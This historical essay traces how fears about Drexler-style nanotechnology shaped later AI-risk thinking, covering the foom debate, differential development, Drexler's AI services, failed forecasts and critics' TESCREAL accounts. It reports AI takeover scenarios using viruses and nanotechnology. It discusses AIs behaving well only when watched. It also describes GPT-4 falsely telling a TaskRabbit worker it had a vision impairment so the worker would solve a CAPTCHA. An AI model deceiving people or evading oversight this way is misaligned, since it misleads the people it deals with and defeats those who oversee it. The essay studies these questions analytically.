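In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal investigated the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". It had no matches on Google Scholar, and the earliest use titotal found was in a Twitter post from September 2021. But researchers had already tried to build diamond-like structures a few atoms at a time. Freitas and Merkle were the main figures in the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s and planned to master the basic steps by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

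Nearly all of the collaboration's work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, bonds them to it and withdraws. Attaching the pair was easy because it releases energy. Withdrawing without the pair was harder, because pulling it back off the surface took less energy than leaving it there. In the simulations, a tool tipped with germanium failed to leave its atoms four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. A later paper reported that germanium worked reliably, which titotal doubted. Two of the tools would also fuse if their tips touched. Smalley had warned of much the same difficulty, which he called "sticky fingers."

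The only experimental team, under the physicist Philip Moriarty at Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months with only a few poor images of its surface. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged microscope tip by pushing it into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. The team then moved to silicon and operated a tiny mechanical switch, but it never placed a carbon atom on diamond. At the current pace of research, titotal guessed, nanofactories of Drexler's kind were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

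In titotal's view, AI wouldn't speed up nanotechnology development as much as people hoped. Good quantum simulations can take weeks even on supercomputers, and they are only approximate, so somebody still has to do experiments. An AI that relied on human laboratories would have to work at human speed, and one that used robotic laboratories would first need people to build them. Either way, people would have a good chance of noticing what the AI was doing.

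One commenter replied that the relevant question was what a million superintelligences could achieve in a few years with an obedient country to help them. The commenter guessed that there was a 50 per cent chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only about a 5 per cent chance that it would consist of diamond-like material. Titotal agreed that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria was very likely possible, but doubted that a million superintelligences would cooperate, so their main disagreement was about AI rather than chemistry. Another commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, had mostly switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria, and titotal pointed out that all bacteria are full of covalent bonds.

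Defenders had made a more general reply a decade earlier. In *For FAI*, a LessWrong discussion from about 2013, one reader treated nanotechnology as one of a dozen technologies that an AI might use, and concluded that at least one of them would probably work. That is right if the technologies succeed or fail independently, since even if each has only a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of the twelve works is 93 per cent. But if slow experiments are the obstacle to all twelve, the technologies may all fail together, and the chance that any of them works could be close to 20 per cent.

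This reply also makes the argument harder to check. Yudkowsky had chosen nanotechnology because people could calculate what it might do, which nobody can do for an unspecified invention. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had trouble accepting even the nanotechnology version. In a blog post named after the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that when self-replicating nanotechnology consumes the Earth's surface in hours or days in these scenarios, part of him insists that there must be practical bottlenecks. A reader replied that every story of an AI apocalypse seems to treat AI as indistinguishable from magic.

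### Takeover stories without assemblers

Yudkowsky and Soares now make their case without depending on nanotechnology. In their supplement they write that their guess about it "isn't critical to the argument", and they deliberately based the book's takeover story on an AI that has no general ability to build with atomic precision. An engineered virus does much of the damage instead. Nanotechnology returns at the end of the story, when the AI has become a superintelligence near the limits of physics. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* lists the technologies used there, including artificial ribosomes, tiny molecular machines and the use of the oceans as a coolant until they boil. For the ocean cooling, they refer readers to Freitas's paper, which identified waste heat as the main limit on how fast replicators could work.

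Other writers in 2025 also chose biological weapons or did not specify the weapon. In the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems infect almost everyone with quietly spreading biological weapons, trigger them, and hunt the survivors with drones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists new weapons of mass destruction among the challenges that would follow if AI compressed a century of progress into a few years. A virus is an easier choice for a writer because even readers who doubt that assemblers are possible accept that pandemics are.

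An early chatbot test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023), gave some support to another step in the old route, in which the AI manipulates a person. GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

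The AI in these stories still needs a way to act quickly, whatever technology it uses. In the *Transcript* of a question session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky compared an AI to a civilisation of a billion John von Neumanns, the famously quick mathematician, thinking 10,000 times faster than people. He thought they would find human helpers "glacially slow" and want faster infrastructure. He had given the same reason for nanotechnology in 2008.

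### The 2008 debate about sudden progress

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI project could improve its system fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself and eventually takes over most industries. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had pursued a more modest version of this plan in the 1960s, but his team didn't come close to displacing anyone.

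Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's team had produced only a tiny part of the progress it depended on. If a group makes 1 per cent of the advances it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own research speeds it up by only half a per cent. A software company must also buy chips and electricity, and it can't improve the factories that supply them. So the more of its supply chain a group contains, the faster it can pull ahead.

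Nanotechnology was Yudkowsky's example of a technology that could contain nearly all of its supply chain. A molecular factory could make its own parts from atoms and its own solar cells for power. But Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt that a one-week lead in replicators would be decisive, even if Freitas was right that some could spread across the Earth in two days. Replicators aren't weapons, so somebody would still have to design those. Self-replication also comes by degrees, since a machine might make 90 or 99 per cent of itself and still need an expensive chip from elsewhere. By the time one country's machines could copy themselves using materials from the environment, its rivals' machines would be copying themselves from prepared materials.

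Yudkowsky also thought that Drexler's assumptions in *Nanosystems* were cautious except on debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. For these reasons, Yudkowsky could now imagine nanotechnology arriving gradually, with no country far ahead. He still wasn't confident that society could survive the mere prospect of it.

Yudkowsky then added uploaded minds to the example. On nanocomputers they might run 10,000 times as fast as people, so they would experience about a year in fifty minutes. If one country made its uploads think 50 per cent faster fifty minutes before anyone else did, it would gain an extra half-year of research in that time and might use it to find further improvements. He called nanotechnology the "simpler and less worrisome case". He expected AI projects to be further apart because they depend more on rare insights,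 and he expected AIs of different designs to have difficulty sharing improvements.

Hanson replied with extracts from his 1999 essay. He thought futurists habitually imagined groups and machines far more self-sufficient than any in a modern economy. Drexler's factory would need complete automation, including quality control and error recovery, and therefore AI far beyond anything that existed. Fabulich had made a similar objection on the Extropians list. Hanson added that even fully automated producers might specialise and trade. Yudkowsky pointed out that most computers do their hard calculations on their own general-purpose chips, though he admitted this proved nothing about nanotechnology.

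Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether talk of a race was dangerous in itself. Hanson argued that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does, so careless talk about winner-take-all technologies could start one. Yudkowsky thought the technologies would create the problem regardless of what anyone believed, because an AI with a decisive lead might expect 10 units of value from trade and 1,000 from taking over the universe.

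So far AI has spread as Hanson expected. At the end of 2026, several companies have models of similar strength, and developers of freely downloadable models are only months behind. But AI also does a growing share of the research that improves it, which Yudkowsky argued would make small leads matter more.

### Which technologies to speed up

Later AI-risk writing kept Bostrom's idea of differential technological development but not the race that had prompted it. Yudkowsky used the idea in his 2008 chapter and sorted policies by how many people must cooperate for them to work. One funder can speed up a useful technology, but slowing a dangerous one requires most of the world to cooperate, and stopping it requires everyone.

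In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom kept the name and his preference for superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, but no longer concluded that people should hurry. He distinguished risks that accumulate while people remain in a dangerous situation, such as an asteroid impact, from the risk of a single step, such as creating a superintelligence. Waiting increases the first kind but may reduce the second, because researchers have longer to prepare. Suppose the accumulating risks total 0.1 per cent a year. A ten-year delay then adds about one percentage point of risk, and is worth it if the extra work would lower the risk from AI by more than that.

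In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018), Umbrello and Baum weighed the effects of atomically precise manufacturing in six areas and judged its effect on AI to be harmful. Yudkowsky had given a similar warning about nanocomputers in 2001.

Later supporters of differential development applied it to other dangers and found older precedents. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* begins with the Mohists of ancient China, who developed and taught defensive warfare so that attacking a city would no longer be worthwhile. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", usually short for "defensive acceleration", which meant speeding up technologies such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He said the "d" could also stand for "decentralisation", "democracy" or "differential", which is Bostrom's word. Bostrom's original argument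 was unusual because he treated superintelligence as the most useful protective technology. Buterin left that out and looked for protection that didn't depend on building a superintelligence first.

It is harder to show that later AI-risk writing took its fear of a first mover from nanotechnology writing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Gubrud had described how much a one-hour lead could matter, but military planners had worried about surprise and head starts long before either of them. Yudkowsky and Soares do make the connection directly, using Bostrom's phrase in their supplement for what replicators would give the first machine to have them.

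### A danger that allows no practice

Drexler wrote in 1986 that people "cannot afford certain kinds of accidents" with replicating assemblers, and in 2002 Bostrom rejected trial and error for existential risks in general. Yudkowsky makes the same point about AI in "A List of Lethalities", arguing that researchers must succeed on the "first critical try" because a failure kills the people who would have learned from it. He thinks they could solve the alignment problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts.

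Researchers can learn less from safely testing an AI than from safely testing a replicator. Drexler could suggest doing risky experiments in a tiny sealed laboratory because a replicator's chemistry is the same inside as outside. An AI may behave well in tests because it is too weak to do anything else or because it recognises that people are watching, and a stronger AI will have options that the weaker one lacked. Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology to explain the difficulty. Developers can't realistically train an AI through a million failed attempts at building a nanosystem, so it would have to learn on easier tasks and carry over its skill and good behaviour to one it had never tried.

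### Drexler's own account of AI

Drexler was already interested in AI before he joined Bostrom's institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) recalled discussing AI safety in about 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write the ideas up, and Drexler joked that he had procrastinated for decades. He also said that for years people could discuss advanced nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that this had since reversed.

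The institute published his full report in 2019. He argued that people had imagined superintelligence as a single agent with goals because the only intelligent systems they knew were people. By 2018 they could see that developers made AI by building systems for particular tasks, or services. AI research consists of such tasks too, so AI can gradually automate it and progress will accelerate. But this progress improves a whole body of technology and need not involve one machine trying to become more powerful. He called the result comprehensive AI services.

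Drexler's clearest example was translation. A superhuman translator would need to know history, chemistry and much about human motives, but it would only turn one piece of text into another. He suggested that similar systems could predict what people would object to, and that an AI making plans could consult those systems. He worried more about people who might use powerful services to harm others than about the services' own aims.

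In 2004 Drexler and Phoenix argued that nobody needs free-living replicators because factories are more useful. In a 2018 talk Drexler argued that superintelligence needn't take the form of one all-powerful agent because separate services could do the work. In both cases he argued that people could get the useful ability without building the independent replicator or agent they feared, which left human misuse as the main danger. The similarity may only reflect the way he thinks as an engineer. The argument is also weaker for AI, because many customers want software that acts on its own, while no manufacturer wants a factory that moves around on its own. Drexler accepted in the talk that many services would be agents, but expected them to have limited tasks. By late 2026 companies were selling agents that work unsupervised for hours.

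Drexler had meanwhile distanced himself somewhat from his first book, *Engines of Creation*. In notes of a January 2015 conversation, Open Philanthropy (2015) recorded that he distinguished the manufacturing in that book from that in *Nanosystems*, and treated "molecular nanotechnology" as a broad and less well-defined term. But in *AI Prospects*, the newsletter he has written since 2024, he connects AI with nanotechnology, arguing that AI methods for designing proteins have reopened the route to molecular machines that he proposed in the 1980s. He also discusses how governments could use very capable AI to build large defensive systems, an idea that recalls the active shields he described in 1986.

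### The failed forecasts

No nanowar occurred between 2003 and 2015, when Yudkowsky had expected one, and no one built an assembler. In 2025, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum reprinted his forecast to mock appeals for AI safety funding. The post also included a forecast from 2000, in which the Singularity Institute expected its own AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

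The post then parodies a kind of moral arithmetic. If the future could contain 10⁵² lives, a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives today. At $3,000 to save a life, donors should be willing to pay $3 quadrillion. The author offers to build friendly AI for $1 million a year. The joke is that this arithmetic, though correct, would justify almost any request. But if this part of the satire is aimed at Yudkowsky, it doesn't apply to him, because he argues that disaster is very likely and doesn't need tiny probabilities.

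The complaint about past forecasts is more serious and goes back years. In about 2013, a commenter in *For FAI* who was 27 when *Engines of Creation* came out objected that nobody held Drexler accountable for his promises from the 1980s.

How much a failed forecast should count depends on why it failed. If one person had given nanowar by 2015 a 70 per cent chance and another had given it 1 per cent, the absence of a war would favour the second person by 0.99 to 0.30, or about 3.3 to 1. That is only moderate evidence, and the first person could still have been right about the danger if the world was lucky. But Yudkowsky also expected nanotechnology itself by 2010, and sixteen years later nobody has an assembler. Because he was wrong about the technology, his prediction of what people would do with it has never been tested.

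AI is different because much of the technology already exists. The evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. Models have improved a great deal since then.

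Yudkowsky was also right about one step of his old route, that an AI could solve protein folding. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", he recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could do this without planet-sized computers. He says he heard this less often after AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem in 2020. The later steps haven't followed, though he had assumed an AI much more capable than AlphaFold.

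The progress of AI shows that he was right to expect powerful machines, although his dates were too early. It doesn't show that he is right about what they will do. A reader of the satirical post warned that a community tends to remember its successful predictions and forget the others, so a few good ones are poor evidence of general reliability. But the case for worry no longer rests on the same few people. Hundreds of scientists, including many leaders of the field, have endorsed a statement, and most of them never predicted a war fought with nanotechnology. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

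## What historians and critics have concluded

AI's success has made historians and critics curious about the small circle of people who worried about AI early. They disagree about whether that circle had several ideas of the future or only one. Few of them set out to study the fear of nanotechnology, so their remarks about it are often incidental and need to be checked against what people wrote and did at the time.

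### Three ideas of how the future arrives

The most careful case for difference comes from Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*. She studied mainly American sources from the 1960s onward on three projects: cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. She found three conceptions of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar, and each has its own idea of what drives history. (The first half of her title is also the title of an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996.)

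Her abstract lists the projects, the conceptions and the driving forces in the same order, without explicitly matching them. Reading across the lists gives this:

| Project | Conception | What drives history |
|---|---|---|
| Cryonics | Promethean | The unlimited liberty of individuals who remake themselves |
| Nanotechnology | Spontaneous | The market, which puts scattered knowledge in order |
| Artificial superintelligence | Scalar | The rational adding-up of individual interests over the long term |

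The idea in the middle row is best known from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner knows enough to run an economy, but prices combine what everybody knows. Drexler fits that row well, since in 1988 he and the programmer Mark Miller published papers on running computer systems as markets. The last row fits Bostrom, who added up future lives.

Taillandier's three conceptions fit the hopes better than the fears. Gubrud wanted treaties and inspections, and Phoenix and Treder at first wanted a central authority to control every nanofactory, so none of them trusted the market with replicators. Den Otter, who hoped to become the first Power himself, was thoroughly Promethean about superintelligence. The Extropians made "spontaneous order" a general principle that applied to everything they cared about. The three conceptions are good evidence that people who wanted a posthuman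 future disagreed about how it would come, but weaker evidence that people who feared assemblers thought differently from people who feared AI.

Taillandier's companion essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, uses different categories. It separates libertarian, liberal and conservative visions, and lists as themes revolutionary change, gradual improvement through the ethical use of technology, and the prevention of existential risk. The order again suggests that the last theme goes with the conservative vision. If so, those who wanted to stop grey goo and those who wanted to stop a hostile AI would both be conservatives in her sense, since both wanted to preserve intelligence and civilisation.

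### Drexler and the limits to growth

In his 2012 book *The Visioneers*, the historian Patrick McCray traced nanotechnology to separate origins. He begins with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome. Its computer models implied that if trends in population, industry, pollution, food and resource use continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years. According to *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray* in Times Higher Education, people who disliked that conclusion could either leave the planet or deploy radically new technology on it.

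Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, campaigned for colonies in orbit. Drexler began as one of his followers and then turned to molecular engineering. His first paper on the subject, listed in the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, appeared in 1981, five years before *Engines of Creation*. A reviewer reports in Reason's *Premature Prophets* that the space colony movement peaked in the late 1970s and the nanotechnology movement in the 1990s.

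McCray uses "visioneer" to mean a trained scientist or engineer who promotes a sweeping technological future and backs it with calculations. In *New Dawn Fades?*, a review on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones adds that visioneers work at some distance from the scientific mainstream and attract enthusiastic movements, which may take the ideas in directions the visioneers don't like. Drexler's later trouble with grey goo fits this description fairly well.

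In McCray's account, nanotechnology came out of worries about scarcity and space, whereas the idea of an intelligence explosion came from Good's argument about machines that design machines. This is evidence of separate origins. But McCray traces the hopes for nanotechnology, and the fears about it may have a different history. Drexler offered nanotechnology as a way to avoid one predicted disaster, much as Yudkowsky later offered AI as a way to avoid the dangers of nanotechnology.

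Jones complained that the book looked almost entirely at the United States and too readily accepted Drexler's own view of why scientists rejected him. In that view, officials and businesses pushed his vision aside because out-of-control nanobots frightened the public. Jones answered that science is competitive and nobody runs it from the top, so a group anywhere in the world that made the vision work would have become famous, whatever Smalley thought. Both explanations could be partly right. Officials may have treated Drexler unfairly, as Jones himself later wrote, and the machines may also have been too hard to build.

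Damour (2018), in *Les nanotechnologies comme technologie transhumaniste*, ties nanotechnology more closely to transhumanism than McCray does. He calls Drexler one of the movement's leading figures and also gives a role to William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist who helped raise public and private money for nanotechnology in the early 2000s. If Damour is right, transhumanists contributed both to the original idea and to the official programme that replaced it. But attracting investment is nearly the opposite of raising an alarm, so Bainbridge's role is weak evidence about who feared nanotechnology.

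### A single first wave

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, treat the early study of existential risk as one body of thought. Their chapter, an updated version of a 2020 essay, describes three waves of research and distinguishes them by their definitions, values, classifications and methods. The first wave was transhumanist and began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. The second came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. The third brought in people who study disasters, ecosystems and public policy.

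Beard and Torres think Bostrom changed what people believed was at stake. Earlier scientists who warned about human extinction had mostly been concerned with the deaths, while Bostrom cared even more about what humanity would fail to become. They cite his estimate that the cluster of galaxies around our own has about 10¹³ stars, each able to support about 10¹⁰ people, which makes 10²³ people a century. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 10¹⁷ lives for every century of settlement. The result is the same whether a replicator or a superintelligence causes the extinction, so for anyone who reasons this way the two fears have a common foundation.

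People could fear nanotechnology without doing any such calculation, however. Gubrud worried about a war that would kill people already alive, and his treaties resemble the proposals of the nuclear scientists whom Beard and Torres place in the field's prehistory. Their own examples also include the British cosmologist Martin Rees, who was outside the transhumanist circle. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he covered nanotechnology among other threats and put civilisation's chance of surviving the century at about 50 per cent.

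Starting the story in 2002 also reduces sixteen years of writing about nanotechnology to background. Beard and Torres mention that Drexler became fully part of the new field, but their account of the first wave has only one sentence on nanofactories, about making almost anything cheaply, and doesn't mention an arms race. They also date the founding of the Singularity Institute to 2005, five years too late. Unlike other writers, they are careful to say that their waves are not cohesive social groups, and that many scholars moved between them without noticing much change in their own views.

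In *Democratising Risk*, a chapter of the same book, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism with two ethical views, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, so they count an extra happy person as a gain. Strong longtermists hold that we should sometimes put the best expected effect on the far future ahead of the needs of people alive now. Cremer and Kemp present the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that individual authors match only roughly, and compare it to "capitalism", a word that covers very different countries.

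They built this model from the most cited and best-known works. Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them. This is a sensible way to find out which ideas prevailed, but it is poor at detecting others, since a sample chosen for fame is likely to leave out people like Gubrud and Phoenix. The model also consists of three values that someone could hold while fearing nanotechnology, AI, both or neither.

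Cremer and Kemp use a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association to show how narrow the movement was. Of the 760 members who responded, 90 per cent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. This suggests that they belonged to a single social world, although young men of similar background can still fear different things.

### The TESCREAL bundle

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue more broadly that seven movements all descend from the eugenics movement and together drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. They group these movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians believe that the Singularity is possible and good and that people should help bring it about. Cosmism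 is closely related to Extropianism and emphasizes spreading through space. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think.

Critics who group seven movements as TESCREAL rely on shared ideas and on people and organisations that turn up in several of the movements. None of the seven is named for nanotechnology, probably because these critics started by asking how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal, the question given in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Researchers who work backwards from today's AI companies will find nanotechnology specialists only where those specialists were also involved with AI.

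The paper's practical argument also applies much better to AI than to nanotechnology. As Jaiswal (2025) explains in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres object to systems without defined uses, because engineers can't make them safe. The restricted nanofactory that Phoenix and Treder proposed in 2003 did have defined uses, since it would have made only products on an approved list.

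Other authors have begun to treat the bundle as settled history. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a November paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, uses it to explain where AI safety came from, and adds that the threat of an apocalypse encourages members of the bundle to build superintelligence first. *The Plan to Singularity* is a very clear early example of that attitude, but the apocalypse Yudkowsky wanted to outrun in 1999 was a war fought with nanotechnology. Historians who leave nanotechnology out therefore cannot explain why he was in a hurry.

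The main objection to the bundle is that it groups people who disagree. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan notes that Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions that would surprise an outsider, such as that human minds aren't unique and that intelligent life should spread to the stars, and thinks the label is useful for pointing this out. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat people who share these assumptions as if they shared a creed. Republicans and Democrats both accept elections, and a medieval peasant might find them hard to tell apart, but accepting elections doesn't predict which party a person votes for.

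The same distinction helps with nanotechnology. Gubrud, Bostrom and Phoenix all assumed that molecular manufacturing was possible, which most chemists doubted. From that premise, Gubrud argued for treaties, Bostrom turned to AI, and Phoenix proposed a locked factory. An outside critic would correctly see three believers in Drexler's machines but miss nearly everything they disagreed about. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes the bundle as a set of "distinct but overlapping communities", a more cautious description that fits the evidence better.

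### Rebranding and salvation

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, argues that transhumanists took up the language of safety largely to become respectable. She relies mainly on a 2002 strategy paper in which James Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots", support government action and concentrate on making new technologies safe and fair. She thinks the advice worked because admitting that their favourite technologies were dangerous let transhumanists present themselves as the people to manage the danger. In her account, effective altruism later carried the same programme into philanthropy and government.

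Hughes's paper shows that at least one leading transhumanist saw advantages in talking about safety. It can't explain where the fear of nanotechnology came from, because that fear is much older. Drexler published "Engines of Destruction" in 1986, at the height of his enthusiasm, and the list members who argued about nanowar in 1999 were talking to one another and had no officials to impress. Joy's essay, which reached the largest audience, called for giving up the research.

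Gleiberman also argues for continuity. She compares the goals the Extropians published from 1988 onward with the projects that a large effective-altruist fund wanted to support in 2022, and finds the core agenda "strikingly the same". Her list of what survived includes space colonies, superintelligent AI, digital minds, prediction markets, cryptocurrencies and charter cities, but not nanotechnology. She mentions nanotechnology elsewhere, mostly in lists of emerging technologies, but doesn't discuss why it fell away. If one programme simply continued under new names, it's odd that it lost what its own FAQ had called one of the two most crucial technologies.

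Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, reaches a similar conclusion in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about technology billionaires. On its page for the book, the publisher Hachette summarizes their vision as trillions of people living in space, practically immortal and served by superintelligent AIs. Becker calls this vision "the ideology of technological salvation" and thinks fear of death underlies it. He quotes Kurzweil's prediction that anyone who lives until 2029 could live another 500 years, because by then medicine will add more than a year to life expectancy every year.

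In Becker's account, nanotechnology is the tool that was supposed to repair bodies, scan brains and make everyone rich. Early transhumanists did want it for these reasons, especially those who had signed up for cryonics. But fear of death explains little of Gubrud's concern about crisis stability or Freitas's interest in infrared satellites. Becker is also mainly interested in beliefs that powerful people hold today, so he has little reason to trace those that have lost support.

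These works are less independent than their number suggests. Torres helped to write two of them, Cremer and Kemp cite Beard and Torres on when the field began, and Gleiberman cites Cremer and Kemp. She also thanks Taillandier for comments, so the two camps have at least read each other's work. The four books and papers that find a single movement are therefore weaker evidence for it than four independent studies would be.

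### What participants remember

In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, his Soft Machines review of Becker, Jones recalls going to a Foresight Vision Weekend in San Francisco in 2005 to argue that nanotechnology should imitate biology. There he met Drexler, Merkle, Hall and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned to end ageing. As he remembers it, the prevailing view was that Drexler's nanotechnology would soon bring great abundance and end disease and old age, and that people would merge with intelligent machines or be surpassed by them. The audience included bloggers, internet millionaires, senior figures from the defence industry and the odd congressman.

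This description of Foresight in 2005 strongly supports the idea of a single outlook. It comes from a sceptic who was uncomfortable there and would have had no motive to make the gathering look more coherent than it was, except perhaps to make it look stranger. But he wrote it about twenty years later, in a review of a book about AI and the people it has made powerful.

That delay is a problem for every recollection of the period, because people who were there now know that AI worked and that nobody built an assembler. Someone who said something shrewd about thinking machines in 1999 has had far more chances to repeat it than someone who said something shrewd about replicators. Interviewers make this worse by asking mostly about AI. As a result, nanotechnology could look like a preliminary to AI even if people at the time gave the two equal attention.

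R. U. Sirius edited the transhumanist magazine *h+*. In Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, a conversation with Torres, he recalls that transhumanists between 2007 and 2010 talked mostly about life extension and other enhancements, with uploading as a very speculative extra. He doesn't mention nanotechnology, yet in the middle of those years the participants in Oxford rated nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction. He may have moved among people with other interests, or he may have forgotten, so his omission isn't evidence that nobody cared about nanotechnology.

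Sirius is more useful on politics. He remembers telling the magazine's backers that he was a leftist with a libertarian streak. One of them said the same of himself, and another wasn't sure even about the libertarian streak. Sirius also found it bizarre that anyone would sacrifice living people for imaginary future ones, and said the idea hadn't circulated much. Torres agreed on both points and said early transhumanists had cared mainly about their own survival and began to think about the far future during the 2000s. Torres added that the TESCREAL label was meant to capture a techno-utopian vision and point to its worst aspects, which had become the most influential.

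This is a large concession for a historian, because a label for the ideas that became influential groups them by what happened later. It may describe Silicon Valley in 2023 quite accurately and still be a bad guide to a mailing list in 1999, when nobody knew which ideas would become influential.

Documents from before AI's recent success provide a partial check on people's memories. The critical blog Amor Mundi was already attacking Kurzweil, Drexler and Moravec together in 2009. In an older post on Soft Machines, *Coming soon (or not)*, Jones similarly grouped de Grey, Drexler and Yudkowsky as "singularitarian thinkers". All three were to appear in a film of Kurzweil's in which an artificial woman named Ramona defeats an attack of self-replicating nanobots. The impression of a single movement therefore predates AI's recent success, and at least one film-maker had already thought of AI as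 the defence against goo. But these critics were outsiders who thought the whole group was wrong, so they had little reason to sort out its internal disagreements. Yudkowsky wrote his account of his own change of mind in 2008, too early for AI's recent success to influence it.

### Ideas and networks

Part of the dispute arises because the writers were comparing different things. Taillandier wrote for "Historical Futures", a series of articles that, according to Boyle in *Iterations*, aims to explore the various forms that ideas of the future take. Someone who looks for variety in a body of texts will usually find it. Gebru and Torres looked for connections among people and movements, which are common in a circle this small.

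The same few people can illustrate both results:

| Person | Whom or what he wanted to rely on | Connection with the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | States bound by treaties | Gave a paper at a Foresight conference |
| Phoenix | At first, a central authority over nanofactories | Ran the Center whose task force Bostrom joined |
| Yudkowsky, in 1999 | The first seed AI | Was a Senior Associate of Foresight |
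| Den Otter | Himself | Wrote to the Extropians list |

These four men had incompatible plans (middle column) but were at most a few introductions apart (right-hand column). A historian of ideas who found several traditions and a historian of networks who found one community could both be right about them.

Each method also involves a choice that can settle the answer in advance. A historian of ideas has to decide how large a disagreement must be before it separates two traditions, and a strict enough standard would place Yudkowsky in 1999 and Yudkowsky in 2003 in different traditions. A historian of networks has to decide what counts as a link. The Extropians' 2,000 or so contributors were a single community if writing to the same mailing list is enough, but Foresight, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the Singularity Institute were probably three separate communities if organisations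 must share paid staff to be linked.

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of predictions about AI, describes a recent case of the same difficulty. After hundreds of experts signed the 2023 statement on extinction, the UN Secretary-General treated it as the view of AI experts in general, although they were deeply divided about whether advanced AI would be a catastrophe or a blessing. The joint statement hid that division, as a shared mailing list or conference can. Historians can learn whether a particular person feared assemblers, AI or both only by reading what that person wrote, and nobody has yet done this for most of the Extropians.
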